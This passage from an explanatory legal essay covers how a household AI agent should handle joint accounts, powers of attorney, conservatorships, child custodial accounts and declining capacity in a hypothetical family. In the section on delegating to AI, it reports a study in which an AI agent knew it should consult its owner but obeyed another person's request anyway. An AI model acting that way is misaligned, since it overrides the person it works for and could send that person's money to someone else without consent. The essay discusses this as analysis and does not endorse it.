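This gives Daniel a financial reason to oppose his mother's gift to Maya, even if he hasn't thought about it, because the gift would reduce what he inherits through the account. An agent can also change the inheritance by accident. If it moves $40,000 into an account in Ruth's name alone to earn more interest, that money may pass under her will instead of going to Daniel.

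The date of a withdrawal can also matter. In *Shirley v. Sailors*, a Georgia case from 2014, a niece shared accounts with an elderly couple and moved some of the money to her own accounts while they were alive. She had to return it to the estate, although she would have received it if she had left it in the shared accounts. Most courts take this view. But in 2012 a Minnesota court let a daughter who had cared for her father without pay keep what she had withdrawn before he died.

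### Joint accounts in the UK

In the UK, the account holders' instructions to the bank determine whether one of them can act alone. UK Finance's *You and your joint account* (2022), a leaflet from the banking industry's trade body, describes two arrangements. With an "either-to-sign" account, each holder can make payments without the other. With a "both-to-sign" account, both must approve every withdrawal. Some banks offer only the first kind, while others let customers require both signatures above a chosen amount.

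One holder can usually ask the bank to change an either-to-sign account to both-to-sign, though not every bank will do it. Changing it back requires both holders and the bank to agree. A household agent could sensibly follow the same rule. Priya alone could require both spouses' approval for payments, but Daniel couldn't remove that requirement without her agreement.

OakNorth's *How does a joint account work?* explains that the UK bank usually acts on an instruction from either holder. If their instructions conflict, it may refuse or suspend transactions until both have clarified what they want. This approach favours neither holder, whereas OpenAI's 2025 rule would let whoever wrote last decide.

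A bank may also freeze the whole account. According to MoneyHelper's *How to sort a problem with your bank account*, any joint holder can ask for this, and the bank unlocks the account only when everyone agrees how to split the money or a court decides. A freeze stops one person from emptying the account, but it can also stop the mortgage payment. UK Finance says the bank may be able to open a separate account for one holder in the meantime.

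HSBC's terms similarly require every holder's authority before it pays out the balance, but only once someone has told it of a dispute. In 2020 the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms, considered the case of Mr T, whose former partner had withdrawn £5,900 from their joint account. He believed that HSBC had blocked her access years earlier. The ombudsman found no evidence that the bank had blocked her access or known of a dispute, and rejected his complaint. In the ombudsman's view, both holders owned and controlled all the money equally, whoever had paid it in.

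The decision didn't settle whether the former partner owed Mr T anything, because the complaint was against HSBC and she took no part in it. UK Finance says that how the holders of a joint account divide the money is a private matter between them and doesn't affect the bank.

Both holders of a joint account are responsible for the whole of an overdraft, even if only one of them spent the money and the other knew nothing about it. If an agent let Daniel run up a £5,000 overdraft on the account he shares with Priya, the bank could ask her for all of it.

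UK practice also differs from Maine's when a holder loses capacity. In England and Wales, the bank may limit the account to essentials such as living expenses and care bills until someone has legal authority to act for that person. In Scotland, the other holder can usually keep using an either-to-sign account. When a holder dies, the balance usually passes automatically to the survivor in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not in Scotland.

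### Whether an agent should copy the bank

The simplest policy for a household agent would be to obey any joint owner, as the bank would, and there are good reasons to do so. Ruth put Daniel on the account, presumably so that he could use it. Most payments are for ordinary things, and an agent that investigated who owned the money behind every grocery bill would be worse than no agent. An agent also can't be sure whether an old transfer was a gift or a loan repayment. If judges need expert accountants to divide a joint account, an agent with only two years of transactions shouldn't be too confident that it can do better.

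But the bank's willingness to pay Daniel is poor evidence that he is entitled to the money. The law protects the bank so that it can make payments without investigating its customers' affairs. The same section of Maine's law doesn't affect the owners' rights against each other, so Ruth can still make a claim against Daniel after the bank has properly paid him. Even the bank doesn't obey every joint owner in all circumstances, since a written objection from Ruth changes the rule it follows.

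An agent also has less reason than a bank to ignore ownership. In a 1931 Ohio case, a bank refused to open an account that let a wife withdraw money only on her husband's behalf, because it would have had to keep checking her withdrawals. A household agent already reads the transactions, so checking them takes much less work. It is also supposed to work for both Ruth and Daniel. The statute protects financial institutions, so it probably wouldn't cover a software company whose agent told the bank to pay.

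The withdrawal may even be a crime. New Hampshire's supreme court held in 2013 that a joint owner who could withdraw money without the victim's permission still had no right to take the victim's share. Montana's supreme court had reached the opposite result in 1999, dismissing a theft charge against a woman who had moved $26,000 from an account she shared with a friend in his eighties. Weisbord and Sterk regard the Montana case as an outlier and found that courts upheld most theft convictions of people who had withdrawn money they hadn't deposited.

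The better policy is to use both rules. The bank's rule determines whether a payment will go through, which is usually all the agent needs to know for household bills or payments that benefit the other owner. When a payment would benefit only the person asking and would clearly exceed their share, the agent should apply the ownership rule and ask the other owner first.

This doesn't require perfect accounts. Whether Daniel's share is $10,000 or $15,000, a $60,000 withdrawal for himself far exceeds it, and would be too much even in a state that presumed equal shares. A $12,000 withdrawal is harder to judge, and a quick question to Ruth would be more useful than a long calculation. Daniel might say he doesn't need her permission because he has her power of attorney. That could let him move her $50,000, but he would have to do it for her.

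## Powers of attorney and other appointed decision-makers

Ruth's power of attorney gives Daniel authority over her money without taking away any of hers. As long as she can make a decision herself, she can overrule him or cancel the power. An agent could easily miss this, because the document names Daniel as the person who can act for her, and he is probably the one who uploads it.

Most US rules on these documents come from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), another model law. It covers money and property but not medical decisions. Recording Law's *Power of Attorney by State* (2026) lists the District of Columbia and 28 states, including Maine, as having adopted the Act by the end of May 2026. Five more states, including Florida and Texas, have modified versions. The other 17, including California and New York, have their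 own statutes. Counts vary because states rewrite the text. The Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act; Create* (2023) counted 30 states before Michigan joined.

### When Daniel's authority starts

Under section 109 of the Act, Ruth's power of attorney takes effect when she signs it, unless it names a later date or event. Daniel may therefore have had authority for years while his mother managed her own affairs, so a valid power isn't evidence that she has lost capacity.

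Ruth could instead have signed a "springing" power, which takes effect only if she becomes incapacitated. Someone must then confirm her incapacity in writing. Ruth can name that person in the document, and she can choose Daniel. If she names nobody, a physician or licensed psychologist decides. So unless she chose Daniel for this, his message that she has seemed confused lately would not start the power. The drafters preferred powers that start immediately, reasoning that anyone Ruth trusts to take over later should be trustworthy enough now. In a 2002 survey of lawyers, 61% said their clients preferred immediate powers, and 23% said their clients preferred springing ones.

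Section 104 makes a power durable unless the document says it ends on incapacity. California, Florida and Texas still require the document to state that it is durable, according to Recording Law. The Act defines incapacity as being unable to manage property or business affairs, for example because of an impairment in making decisions "even with the use of technological assistance". If Ruth can manage her own money because the AI agent explains her bank statements to her, that help might be part of the reason she isn't incapacitated.

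Ruth could also have appointed both of her children. Section 111 lets co-attorneys act independently unless the document requires them to agree, so Maya could buy back an investment that Daniel had just sold. The official comment warns that co-attorneys may compete for control of an incapacitated person's property, and recommends naming one attorney and a successor. An attorney who knows that another is breaching a duty must tell Ruth or, if she is incapacitated, take reasonable steps to protect her.

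### Ruth's wishes before Daniel's judgement

Section 114 of the Act gives Daniel three duties that the document can't remove. He must act in good faith, stay within the authority Ruth gave him, and do what he knows she reasonably expects. He may rely on his own view of her best interest only where he doesn't know her expectations.

Suppose Ruth pays a gardener $200 a month, and Daniel tells the agent to cancel because a cheaper firm would do the same work. If Daniel knows that Ruth wants to keep the gardener, he should keep paying, even though cancelling might well be in her financial interest. Ruth can also tell the agent directly to keep the gardener, and the agent should follow her instruction while she has capacity for that decision.

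AI agents are particularly likely to get this wrong, because a model that looks for the person with the most authority will find a legal document with Daniel's name on it. Under the Act's standard form, the attorney can act "whether or not you are able to act for yourself". Ruth and Daniel can therefore both give instructions about Ruth's money, but Daniel does so on her behalf.

Ruth's wishes still come first after she loses capacity. The drafters chose this approach, known as substituted judgment, because it protects self-determination better than a best-interest test. What Ruth tells the agent about the gardener today could therefore determine what Daniel should do in three years, and the agent may have the best record of it. The word "reasonably" gives Daniel some discretion. If the gardener's fees would leave Ruth unable to pay for care, he could argue that she wouldn't reasonably expect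 him to continue.

Section 114 also sets default duties, which Ruth can change in the document:

- act loyally for her benefit
- avoid conflicts of interest that would impair his impartiality
- act with ordinary care, competence and diligence
- keep records of everything he receives and spends for her
- cooperate with whoever makes her health-care decisions
- try to preserve her estate plan, if he knows it and it serves her best interest.

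Michigan law requires attorneys to keep records. It also requires them to sign an acknowledgment of their duties before using a durable power of attorney, although failing to sign doesn't remove their authority, according to the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency.

Daniel can benefit from a decision and still be loyal to his mother. The traditional rule required an attorney to act solely for the principal, but the Act relaxes it because most attorneys are relatives who share property with the principal or expect to inherit. Daniel could use his mother's money to repair her roof even though he may inherit the house. Using her money to repair his own roof is different, because she gets nothing from it.

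But Ruth may want to help Daniel. Whitton (2013), a law professor who served as the Act's Reporter, warns that doing what the principal expects can inadvertently conflict with the default duties of loyalty. The official comment's example is someone who wants to invest in a business their attorney owns. The drafters recommend writing such wishes into the power of attorney. If Ruth wants to pay for Daniel's roof, a sentence in the document would be much better evidence than Daniel's memory of a conversation.

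### What Maya can do about it

Under the Act, Maya can't make Daniel show her the accounts. Ruth can demand them, and so can a guardian, conservator or other fiduciary acting for her, or a government agency that protects her welfare. Daniel then has 30 days to comply, or to explain in writing why he needs up to 30 more. The drafters kept the list short to protect Ruth's financial privacy. Virginia's version is broader. According to Recording Law, it requires someone acting under a power of attorney to disclose the past five years of transactions to certain people who believe in good faith that the principal may lack capacity.

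Maya can still go to court, because Section 116 lets a principal's descendants, caregivers and others ask for a review of an attorney's conduct. If Ruth objects, the court must dismiss the case unless it finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the power. So when Maya tells the agent to stop all payments to Daniel, the agent shouldn't treat her as having authority, but it could tell her about this option.

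### What Ruth has to authorise expressly

Section 201 of the Act lists acts that Daniel may carry out only if the power expressly allows them:

- create, change or end a trust during Ruth's lifetime
- make a gift
- create or change rights of survivorship
- create or change a beneficiary designation
- delegate his authority
- waive Ruth's right to benefit from a joint and survivor annuity, including a survivor benefit in a retirement plan
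- exercise fiduciary powers that Ruth herself is allowed to delegate
- in some states, refuse property on her behalf, such as an inheritance.

A power to do everything Ruth could do doesn't cover these acts. On the standard form, she has to initial each one, under a warning that they could significantly reduce her property or change who receives it when she dies. This makes the form unusually easy for an AI agent to check, because Daniel can't make gifts if the line for them is blank.

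Some acts on the list look like routine administration. For example, if Daniel moves Ruth's savings from her own account into a joint account, he may create a right of survivorship.

Section 217 limits even an express power to make gifts. Unless the document says otherwise, gifts to each recipient can't exceed the annual federal gift-tax exclusion, $19,000 in 2026. Gifts must also fit Ruth's known objectives or, if Daniel doesn't know them, her best interest. An attorney who isn't her spouse, ancestor or descendant can't make gifts to themselves or to anyone they must legally support, unless the document permits it. This rule would stop Priya, as a daughter-in-law, from making gifts to herself, but it wouldn't stop Daniel from making gifts to himself.

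States are also updating their power of attorney forms to cover digital property. GovBuddy's *AB 2199* (2026) describes a California bill that revises the state's form to include options for letting an attorney manage digital assets, including the content of electronic communications. Ruth's past conversations with an AI agent could raise the same question of access, and she may not want Daniel to read them just because he pays her bills.

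### Whether Daniel can hand his decisions to an AI agent

If Daniel decides to pay his mother Ruth's $180 electricity bill and the agent sends the money, he has used a tool, much as he would use automatic payments. But if he tells the agent to look after her finances and it starts choosing which investments to sell, the agent is making choices that Ruth trusted Daniel to make.

Delegation needs an express grant, and the standard form describes it as authorising "another person" to use the attorney's authority. Daniel needs no such grant to hire a lawyer, an accountant or an investment manager who makes decisions independently, because section 203 of the Act allows it. He could therefore probably hire an investment firm that uses AI. A consumer AI subscription fits that section less well, because the provider hasn't agreed to advise Ruth and the software isn't a person Daniel can hire.

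This affects who is liable for mistakes. Section 114 protects an attorney from liability for the errors of a person he has hired, provided that he chose and monitored that person carefully. The Act predates AI agents. A court might extend the protection to them by analogy, but Daniel can't count on that. If his AI agent sold Ruth's investments at a bad moment, a court could well treat the sale as his own act and ask whether he had been careful.

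It is safer for Daniel to make the decisions and let the agent carry them out within narrow limits, such as paying Ruth's existing utility bills up to $300 each. Ruth could also use the form's space for special instructions to state what software he may use and for which tasks. That would at least show what she expected.

An AI system can't be Ruth's attorney under the Act. Section 102 requires an attorney to be a "person", defined as an individual, a corporation or another legal or commercial entity, and software is none of these. The company that runs the system is a legal entity and could in principle accept the role, but it would then owe Ruth all of an attorney's duties.

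Some legal scholars have argued for giving software legal personhood. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think this would be a mistake because it could shield the people and companies responsible from liability. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024. If Daniel's agent misspent Ruth's money, he probably couldn't avoid liability by blaming the software either.

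The case against AI attorneys rests on legal duties as well as definitions. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, measures AI agents against the duties that US law imposes on people who act for others. One rule is that nobody may serve several principals without the informed consent of all of them, so a household agent would need that consent from Ruth, Daniel and Priya from the start. The paper also describes an AI agent that recognised it should consult its owner before obeying someone else's request, then obeyed anyway. An agent with that flaw would pay Daniel without consulting Ruth. The law's main remedy, making a disloyal attorney repay the money, has no effect on software that owns nothing.

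Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about control, arguing that the interfaces through which programs send each other requests can restrain an AI agent more firmly than the law restrains a person. For example, a payment system can reject every payment above $500. But such a limit doesn't distinguish a $400 payment for Ruth from one for Daniel. Desai and Riedl also find that computer science has no equivalent of the duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include these duties in training. For now, Daniel should supervise the agent.

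### Who must accept the power, and how it ends

Banks often hesitate to accept powers of attorney. In the drafters' 2002 survey, 63% of lawyers reported occasional difficulty and 17% frequent difficulty. To address this, the Act protects those who accept a power and penalises those who refuse without good reason. Both rules apply only if the power appears to have been notarised.

Under section 119, a bank that accepts such a power in good faith may rely on it even if Daniel is exceeding his authority, unless the bank actually knows that he is. It can ask him to certify facts under penalty of perjury, but it doesn't have to investigate. Section 120 gives the bank seven business days to accept the power or to ask for a certification, a translation or a lawyer's opinion. If it asks for one of these, it has five business days after receiving it to accept the power. If the bank wrongly refuses,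 a court can order it to accept the power and pay the legal costs.

The bank may refuse if:

- it wouldn't have to carry out the transaction for Ruth herself
- the transaction would conflict with federal law
- it knows that the power or Daniel's authority has ended
- Daniel refuses to provide the certification, translation or opinion it asked for
- it believes in good faith that the power is invalid or doesn't cover the act
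- it has reported suspected abuse by Daniel or someone working with him, or knows that somebody else has.

States can choose to apply these penalties to all notarised powers or only to those on the standard form.

A household agent will often have more information than the bank. If Ruth has told it that she doesn't want a payment, it shouldn't act as if it had seen only the document. It is less clear whether the company behind the agent would legally "know" what Ruth wrote, because under the Act an organisation's knowledge depends on what the employee handling the transaction knows, and here there may be no employee.

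A power of attorney ends if Ruth dies or revokes it, or if Daniel dies, resigns or becomes incapacitated and she has named no successor. It can also end when its purpose is complete or on terms Ruth wrote into it, but it doesn't lapse just because it is old. A spouse's authority as attorney normally ends when either spouse files for divorce, annulment or legal separation. Signing a new power doesn't cancel an old one unless the new document states that it does, so Ruth could appoint Maya and accidentally leave Daniel in place.

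If Ruth revokes the power of attorney, the agent should stop following Daniel as her attorney and remind her to tell him and the bank, because people who don't know that a power has ended may still rely on it in good faith. When she dies, his authority as attorney ends at once, even though he may then own the joint account as the survivor.

A relative might respond that Ruth revoked the power only because she was confused. A Hawaii bill would have imposed a waiting period on such changes when the principal had been diagnosed with cognitive deficits. It failed in January 2026, according to Civil Beat's *SB 595* (2025). A waiting period could stop a manipulative relative from getting Ruth to replace Daniel, but it would also give a dishonest attorney more time with her money.

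### Lasting powers in England and Wales

The equivalent document in England and Wales is a lasting power of attorney, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. One type covers property and another covers health and welfare. Neither is valid until the Office of the Public Guardian, a government agency, has registered it, so an agent shouldn't act on a document that Ruth has only signed.

Once a property power is registered, the attorney can use it while the donor, the person who made it, still has capacity, but only with the donor's permission. The donor can also restrict the power to times when they lack capacity. An attorney can use a health and welfare power only when the donor lacks capacity.

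English law treats several attorneys as appointed jointly unless the document says otherwise, so they must all agree, whereas the American default lets each act alone. The donor can instead appoint them "jointly and severally", which lets each act alone, or require agreement only on certain decisions, such as selling the house. If Ruth appointed Daniel and Maya and wrote nothing more, the agent could take instructions from either of them in Maine but would need instructions from both in England.

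Under English law, when Ruth can't make a decision, her attorney must act in her best interests and consider her past and present wishes in judging what those are. The American Act puts her known, reasonable expectations first. The two rules will usually lead to the same result, though an English attorney might have a somewhat stronger case for changing the gardener.

The rules on gifts are stricter. Without permission from the Court of Protection, which handles the affairs of people who lack capacity, an attorney may give only customary presents on occasions such as birthdays and weddings, and donations to charities that the donor supported or might have supported. The amounts must be reasonable for the size of the donor's estate. An attorney must be an adult or, for managing property, a trust corporation, so software can't be an attorney in England either. Attorneys can take advice but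 generally can't let someone else make their decisions.

The Powers of Attorney Act 2023 would introduce electronic registration and identity checks, allow only the donor to apply for registration, and let more people object. These main reforms take effect only when the government makes regulations, and they were not in force as of 2025. A smaller change, in force since November 2023, allows chartered legal executives, a type of lawyer, to certify copies of powers of attorney.

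### Conservators, deputies, trustees and payees

If Ruth lost capacity without having signed a power of attorney, a US court could appoint a conservator (called a guardian in some states) to manage her property. The court's order determines how much of Ruth's authority moves to the conservator, so the AI agent needs to see the order rather than rely on the conservator's title.

If a court appoints a conservator for Ruth, Daniel's power of attorney continues under section 108 of the Act unless the court limits, suspends or ends it, but he becomes accountable to the conservator as well as to Ruth. Older law let the conservator revoke the power. The drafters wanted to respect a person's choice of attorney and to discourage relatives from going to court just to get around that attorney. If Daniel and the conservator give conflicting instructions, the AI agent should ask for the court order before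 it moves any money.

People who can't manage alone can sometimes keep control through supported decision-making, in which someone helps them make a decision instead of making it for them. Kansas's new guardianship and conservatorship laws, in effect since January 1, 2026, address this approach, according to the Kansas Judicial Council. An AI agent might also provide this kind of help well.

The English counterpart of a conservator is a deputy, appointed by the Court of Protection. A deputy can't make a decision that they know, or have reasonable grounds to believe, the person can make themselves. A deputy might therefore have authority over Ruth's investments but not her weekly shopping.

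A trustee has authority only over the property in the trust. If Ruth had put $50,000 into a trust managed by Maya, Maya could give instructions about that money but not about the rest of Ruth's savings. Daniel's power of attorney wouldn't let him spend the trust's money. Even if Ruth could change the trust herself, Daniel could change it for her only if his power of attorney expressly allowed it.

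The Social Security Administration doesn't accept a power of attorney for managing someone's benefits, according to Recording Law, and instead appoints a representative payee. The Department of Veterans Affairs also appoints its own fiduciaries. If Social Security chose Maya as Ruth's payee, Maya would manage the monthly benefit while Daniel managed Ruth's savings. A payee must spend the money on the beneficiary's needs and save what is left. The payee also can't own any part of the account that receives the benefit, so if Daniel were the payee, the benefit couldn't go into the joint account.

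### Money that belongs to a child

Suppose Daniel and Priya have a ten-year-old daughter, and Ruth puts $5,000 in a custodial account for her with Priya as custodian. Under the Uniform Transfers to Minors Act, another model law that nearly all states have adopted, the money belongs to the girl. Priya can invest it or spend it for her daughter's benefit, but she can't put it toward the roof or the credit cards. Daniel is equally the girl's parent, but he isn't the custodian, so he can't make these decisions. The girl can't order a withdrawal either.

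Being a parent usually isn't enough to control a large sum that belongs to a child. In many states, a court must appoint someone to manage the money unless it is already in a custodial account or trust. Money in an account in the parents' own names generally still belongs to them, even if they call it the college fund.

The custodian must hand over what remains when the child reaches the age set by state law, usually 18 or 21. An agent should record that date when it connects the account, because Priya's instructions lose their authority then, even if her login still works. The rules on moving the money earlier also vary by state. The Indiana General Assembly's *SB 71* (2026), as amended in the state senate in January, would let a custodian transfer the money to certain trusts or accounts without a court order.

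| Role | What the person may instruct | What ends the role |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney under the US model Act | Transactions the document covers; gifts and other listed acts only with an express grant | Revocation; either person's death; the attorney's resignation or incapacity; sometimes divorce |
| Attorney under an English lasting power for property | Transactions the document covers, after registration and with the donor's permission while they have capacity | Revocation; either person's death; the attorney's incapacity or bankruptcy; sometimes divorce |
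| Conservator (US) | Transactions the court order covers | Court order; the protected person's death |
| Deputy (England and Wales) | Decisions the court order covers and the person can't make | Court order or its expiry; the person's death |
| Trustee | Transactions with the trust's assets, under its terms | Resignation, removal or death; the end of the trust |
| Social Security representative payee | Spending and saving the benefits for the beneficiary | Social Security's decision to replace the payee or pay the beneficiary directly; the beneficiary's death |
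| Custodian of a child's money | Investing it and spending it for the child's benefit | The child reaching the set age; the custodian's resignation, removal or death |

### A $15,000 gift from Ruth to Daniel

Suppose Daniel writes that, as his mother's attorney, he is giving himself $15,000 of her savings. Ruth sees the message and tells the agent not to send it. She has capacity for this decision, and the family lives in a state that has adopted the Act.

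The agent should first separate Daniel's role as joint owner from his role as Ruth's attorney. As joint owner, he could withdraw the $10,000 of the joint account that is already his under the net-contribution rule. But he has asked for a gift of Ruth's money, so he needs authority as her attorney.

Next, the agent should read the power of attorney. If Ruth didn't expressly authorise gifts in it, Daniel can't make this one. If she did, an agent that checked only the document, the amount and the family relationship would send the money, because the gift is below the $19,000 cap and the rule against attorneys paying themselves doesn't apply to a son.

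Daniel knows that Ruth doesn't want to make the gift, so sections 114 and 217 don't let him make it for her. Her refusal is enough, even if she gives no reason and doesn't revoke the power. The AI agent should decline to make the payment and tell Daniel why, but it can keep following his instructions to pay her bills.

Even if Daniel's mother agreed last month, his opinion that she is now confused shouldn't cancel her refusal, especially when he would receive the money. If a proper assessment found that she could no longer make this decision, the agent still couldn't simply go back to last month's answer. Both answers would be evidence of what she expects, and if they left her wishes unclear, Daniel would have to show that the gift was in her best interest. The factors in Section 217 include her property, future needs, taxes, eligibility for public benefits and history of making gifts. Daniel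 would have a better argument if Ruth had given each of her children $15,000 every Christmas. But she has $90,000 and may soon need care, and a large gift can delay eligibility for Medicaid, the public program that pays for much of the nursing-home care in the United States.

The agent's refusal doesn't stop the bank from paying Daniel, so the agent should also remind Ruth that she can write to the bank to object.

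## When a family member's mental capacity is declining

Even if Daniel is right that his mother, Ruth, is confused, that isn't enough for him or an AI agent to decide that she can no longer control her own money. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. It also requires that people get all practicable help with a decision before anyone treats them as unable to make it. An unwise decision doesn't by itself show incapacity, so if Ruth wants to spend $6,000 on a cruise even though she gets seasick, that doesn't prove she lacks capacity.

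### The legal and medical tests

Under section 2 of the Act, a person lacks capacity in a matter if they can't make a decision about it at the time because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. So Ruth can only lack capacity for a particular matter at a particular time. The impairment may be temporary, and her age or appearance alone can't establish that she lacks capacity.

Section 3 of the Act sets out what she has to be able to do:

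- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision, by any means.

Ruth needs all four abilities, but under the Act she can show understanding by following a simple explanation or a picture, and she can have capacity even if she retains the information only briefly. If she makes a decision at lunch and has forgotten the conversation by dinner, the decision can still stand.

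When assessing capacity, courts begin by identifying the decision and the information needed to make it. The Court of Appeal restated this approach in *Johnston v Financial Ombudsman Service*, a 2025 case covered in 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2025), a newsletter by London barristers. Capacity can differ even between closely related decisions. In 2026, 39 Essex Chambers pointed out that someone who can't manage their state benefits may still have the capacity to pay another person to do it. Ruth might likewise be unable to manage her investments but able to choose who should.

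Capacity can also return. 39 Essex Chambers reported on a man whom a doctor found able to manage his property in June 2024, although earlier assessments had apparently found that he could not. The doctor thought the man had probably improved because he had stopped drinking and had received support for a year. An agent should therefore never store "Ruth lacks capacity" as a permanent fact.

In the United States, the details vary by state, but doctors generally look for four abilities that *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (Appelbaum and Grisso, 1988) drew from legal standards. A person must be able to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate their situation and its consequences, and reason about the options. Appreciation means accepting that the information applies to oneself. The English Act deliberately leaves the word out, but *Applying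 decision-making capacity criteria in practice* found that appreciation was the most common kind of reason English judges gave for their findings in the cases it examined.

Appelbaum and Grisso wrote about medical treatment. *The WALLET Study*, on early memory loss and personal finance, describes a scale that rates the same abilities in financial decisions. The rating is based on a decision the person is actually facing, not a made-up one.

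### A bill and a loan

Suppose Ruth asks the agent one morning to pay a $180 electricity bill. That afternoon, she asks it to accept a lender's offer of a $40,000 loan, secured on her house, for a new kitchen. At 8% interest over ten years, she would repay about $485 a month, and the interest would total roughly $18,000.

| Ability | $180 electricity bill | $40,000 loan |
|---|---|---|
| Communicate a choice | She says she wants to pay | She says she wants the loan, and doesn't keep reversing her answer |
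| Understand | She knows that she owes the company for electricity | She knows the monthly payment, the term and the interest, and that the lender could take the house |
| Appreciate | She accepts that the bill is hers | She accepts that she could lose her own home, and can relate the payments to her own income |
| Reason | She can explain why she should pay | She can compare the loan with using her savings, buying a cheaper kitchen or keeping the old one |

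Ruth could have capacity for the bill and lack it for the loan on the same day, partly because the loan involves more information. Assessors also tend to set a stricter test when a mistake would be more serious. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, defends this "sliding scale" as sensible policy and a fair description of what courts do, though he notes that some commentators object to it. Their objection has merit, because an assessor who dislikes Ruth's kitchen could keep raising the standard until she fails.

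The important question is how Ruth reaches her decision. She might say she wants to keep her savings for a care home and thinks the kitchen is worth $18,000 in interest. Most financial advisers would probably disagree, but she has weighed the options. If she recites the monthly payment correctly and then says the lender is giving her the money as a prize, she probably doesn't appreciate what she is agreeing to.

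### Why an agent shouldn't assess capacity

Even doctors find it hard to judge mental capacity. In one study that Appelbaum describes, five doctors watched recordings of capacity assessments and agreed no more often than chance would predict. Agreement rose from 0.14 to 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, when doctors had specific legal criteria. Appelbaum recommends at least two evaluations at different times, if possible, before anyone concludes that a patient lacks capacity.

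Doctors sometimes fail to notice that a patient lacks capacity. Another study estimated that up to 48% of 302 hospital patients couldn't consent to treatment, and their clinical teams had recognized this in only about a quarter of those patients. Doctors also sometimes wrongly treat a diagnosis of dementia as proof of incapacity. According to Appelbaum, more than half of people with mild to moderate dementia may have impaired capacity for treatment decisions, which leaves many who don't.

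One financial assessment in *Financial capacity in frontotemporal dementia and related presentations* is a structured interview with 46 items that usually lasts 30 to 40 minutes. An agent has only a few typed messages from Ruth, and it may not know whether Daniel was sitting beside her when she wrote them.

The rules also change. The main official code of practice for the English Act hasn't changed since 2007 and is out of date in significant ways, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*. An agent that relied on that code would get parts of English law wrong.

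UK guidance for banks and utility companies offers a better model. As 39 Essex Chambers summarises it, staff aren't expected to assess a customer's capacity, but they should know how to check the documents that let someone else act for the customer, and should report concerns about that person to the Office of the Public Guardian. A household agent could work similarly, leaving the assessment to a professional and any formal ruling the family needs to a court.

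### What financial records show before a diagnosis

An agent will still see things that a doctor doesn't, because trouble with money is often among the earliest signs of dementia. *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2020) linked credit reports from 1999 to 2018 to the medical records of 81,364 people on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Everyone in the study lived alone, so no spouse could take over the bills. Doctors diagnosed 27,302 of them with dementia during the study.

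Six years before diagnosis, 7.7% of people later diagnosed with dementia had a payment at least 30 days late, compared with 7.3% of similar people who were never diagnosed. By the quarter after diagnosis, the figures were 7.9% and 6.9%. Low credit scores also became more common, starting two and a half years before diagnosis. There was no such rise before diagnoses of arthritis or glaucoma, or before hip fractures, so poor health in general probably doesn't explain the pattern.

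Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders*, studied 2.4 million people, 477,324 of whom received a dementia diagnosis. This study, which began at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared each person's record with their own earlier record as well as with people who had no diagnosis. About 7.6% of those who later received a diagnosis were behind on a payment at the start of the comparison. The probability then rose as diagnosis approached:

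| Time before diagnosis | Increase in the probability of a missed payment |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.49 percentage points |
| 3 years | 0.69 percentage points |
| 2 years | 1.0 percentage points |
| Final year | 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points |

Credit card problems began about six years before diagnosis and mortgage problems about three. Two years before diagnosis, credit scores had fallen by 4.1 points among single people, but still by 2.2 points among people living with a partner, on a scale from 280 to 850. At that stage, missed payments had risen about three times as much for Black people as for White people, which the researchers partly attribute to Black people being diagnosed later.

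Gresenz and colleagues found that the effect on missed payments for single people a year before diagnosis was 2.8 times as large as Nicholas and colleagues had estimated. The newer estimates are probably more accurate because Gresenz and colleagues matched credit and medical records by Social Security number, while Nicholas and colleagues used details such as birth dates and addresses, which can produce wrong matches. Nicholas and colleagues also found that problems appeared years earlier in areas where fewer people had gone to college, but Gresenz and colleagues found almost no difference in timing.

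Bank transactions contain much more detail than credit reports. *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used records from Lloyds Banking Group in the UK to study 16,742 customers whose attorneys had registered a power of attorney and told the bank that the customer had lost financial capacity. It compared them with 50,226 similar customers on 344 measures of financial behaviour over the previous ten years.

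In the last five years before registration, the customers who lost capacity were less likely to spend money on clothes (by 9.1 percentage points), hotels (9.6) and gardening (7.9). They were more likely to pay gas and electricity bills, perhaps because they spent more time at home. Differences in charity donations, insurance and household bills were already visible ten years before registration. Obvious mistakes such as lost cards and new PINs began to rise much later, about two years before registration.

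Many of these differences are small. Over the five years, the customers who lost capacity asked for about two more PIN resets a month per thousand people. The largest gap reported, almost 30 percentage points, was in the share receiving attendance allowance, a state benefit for people who need help with personal care. But by the time somebody receives it, others already know that the person needs help, and the reason may be physical.

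The bank's records also contained no medical diagnoses, so Trendl and colleagues had to rely on what attorneys told the bank. In Ruth's family, that would mean relying on Daniel's account.

### What an agent should do about warning signs

An agent could not diagnose Ruth from any of this. Six years before diagnosis, the gap that Nicholas and colleagues found was only four people in 1,000. Before the researchers adjusted for age, health and other differences, the averages over the whole study were identical, at 7.8%. Even in the study by Gresenz and colleagues, which found larger effects, about nine in ten people were up to date with their payments in the year before diagnosis.

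An agent could predict dementia better by combining many signs, but even a perfect prediction wouldn't show that Ruth can't decide about the kitchen loan. *Conceptualisation of financial capability in adults with acquired cognitive impairment* reviews work by some Australian researchers who argue that capacity depends on understanding and appreciating information, not on performing tasks. On this view, Ruth could forget her PIN every week and still be able to decide whom to give money to.

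Ignoring the signs would also be a mistake. Nicholas and colleagues estimate that late payments cost households in their sample $383 to $670 in extra interest and fees over the four years before diagnosis. Ruth could probably afford that, but losing her home over an unpaid mortgage or her savings to fraud would be far worse. Older people often underestimate their own decline, so an agent that waits for Ruth to ask for help may wait too long.

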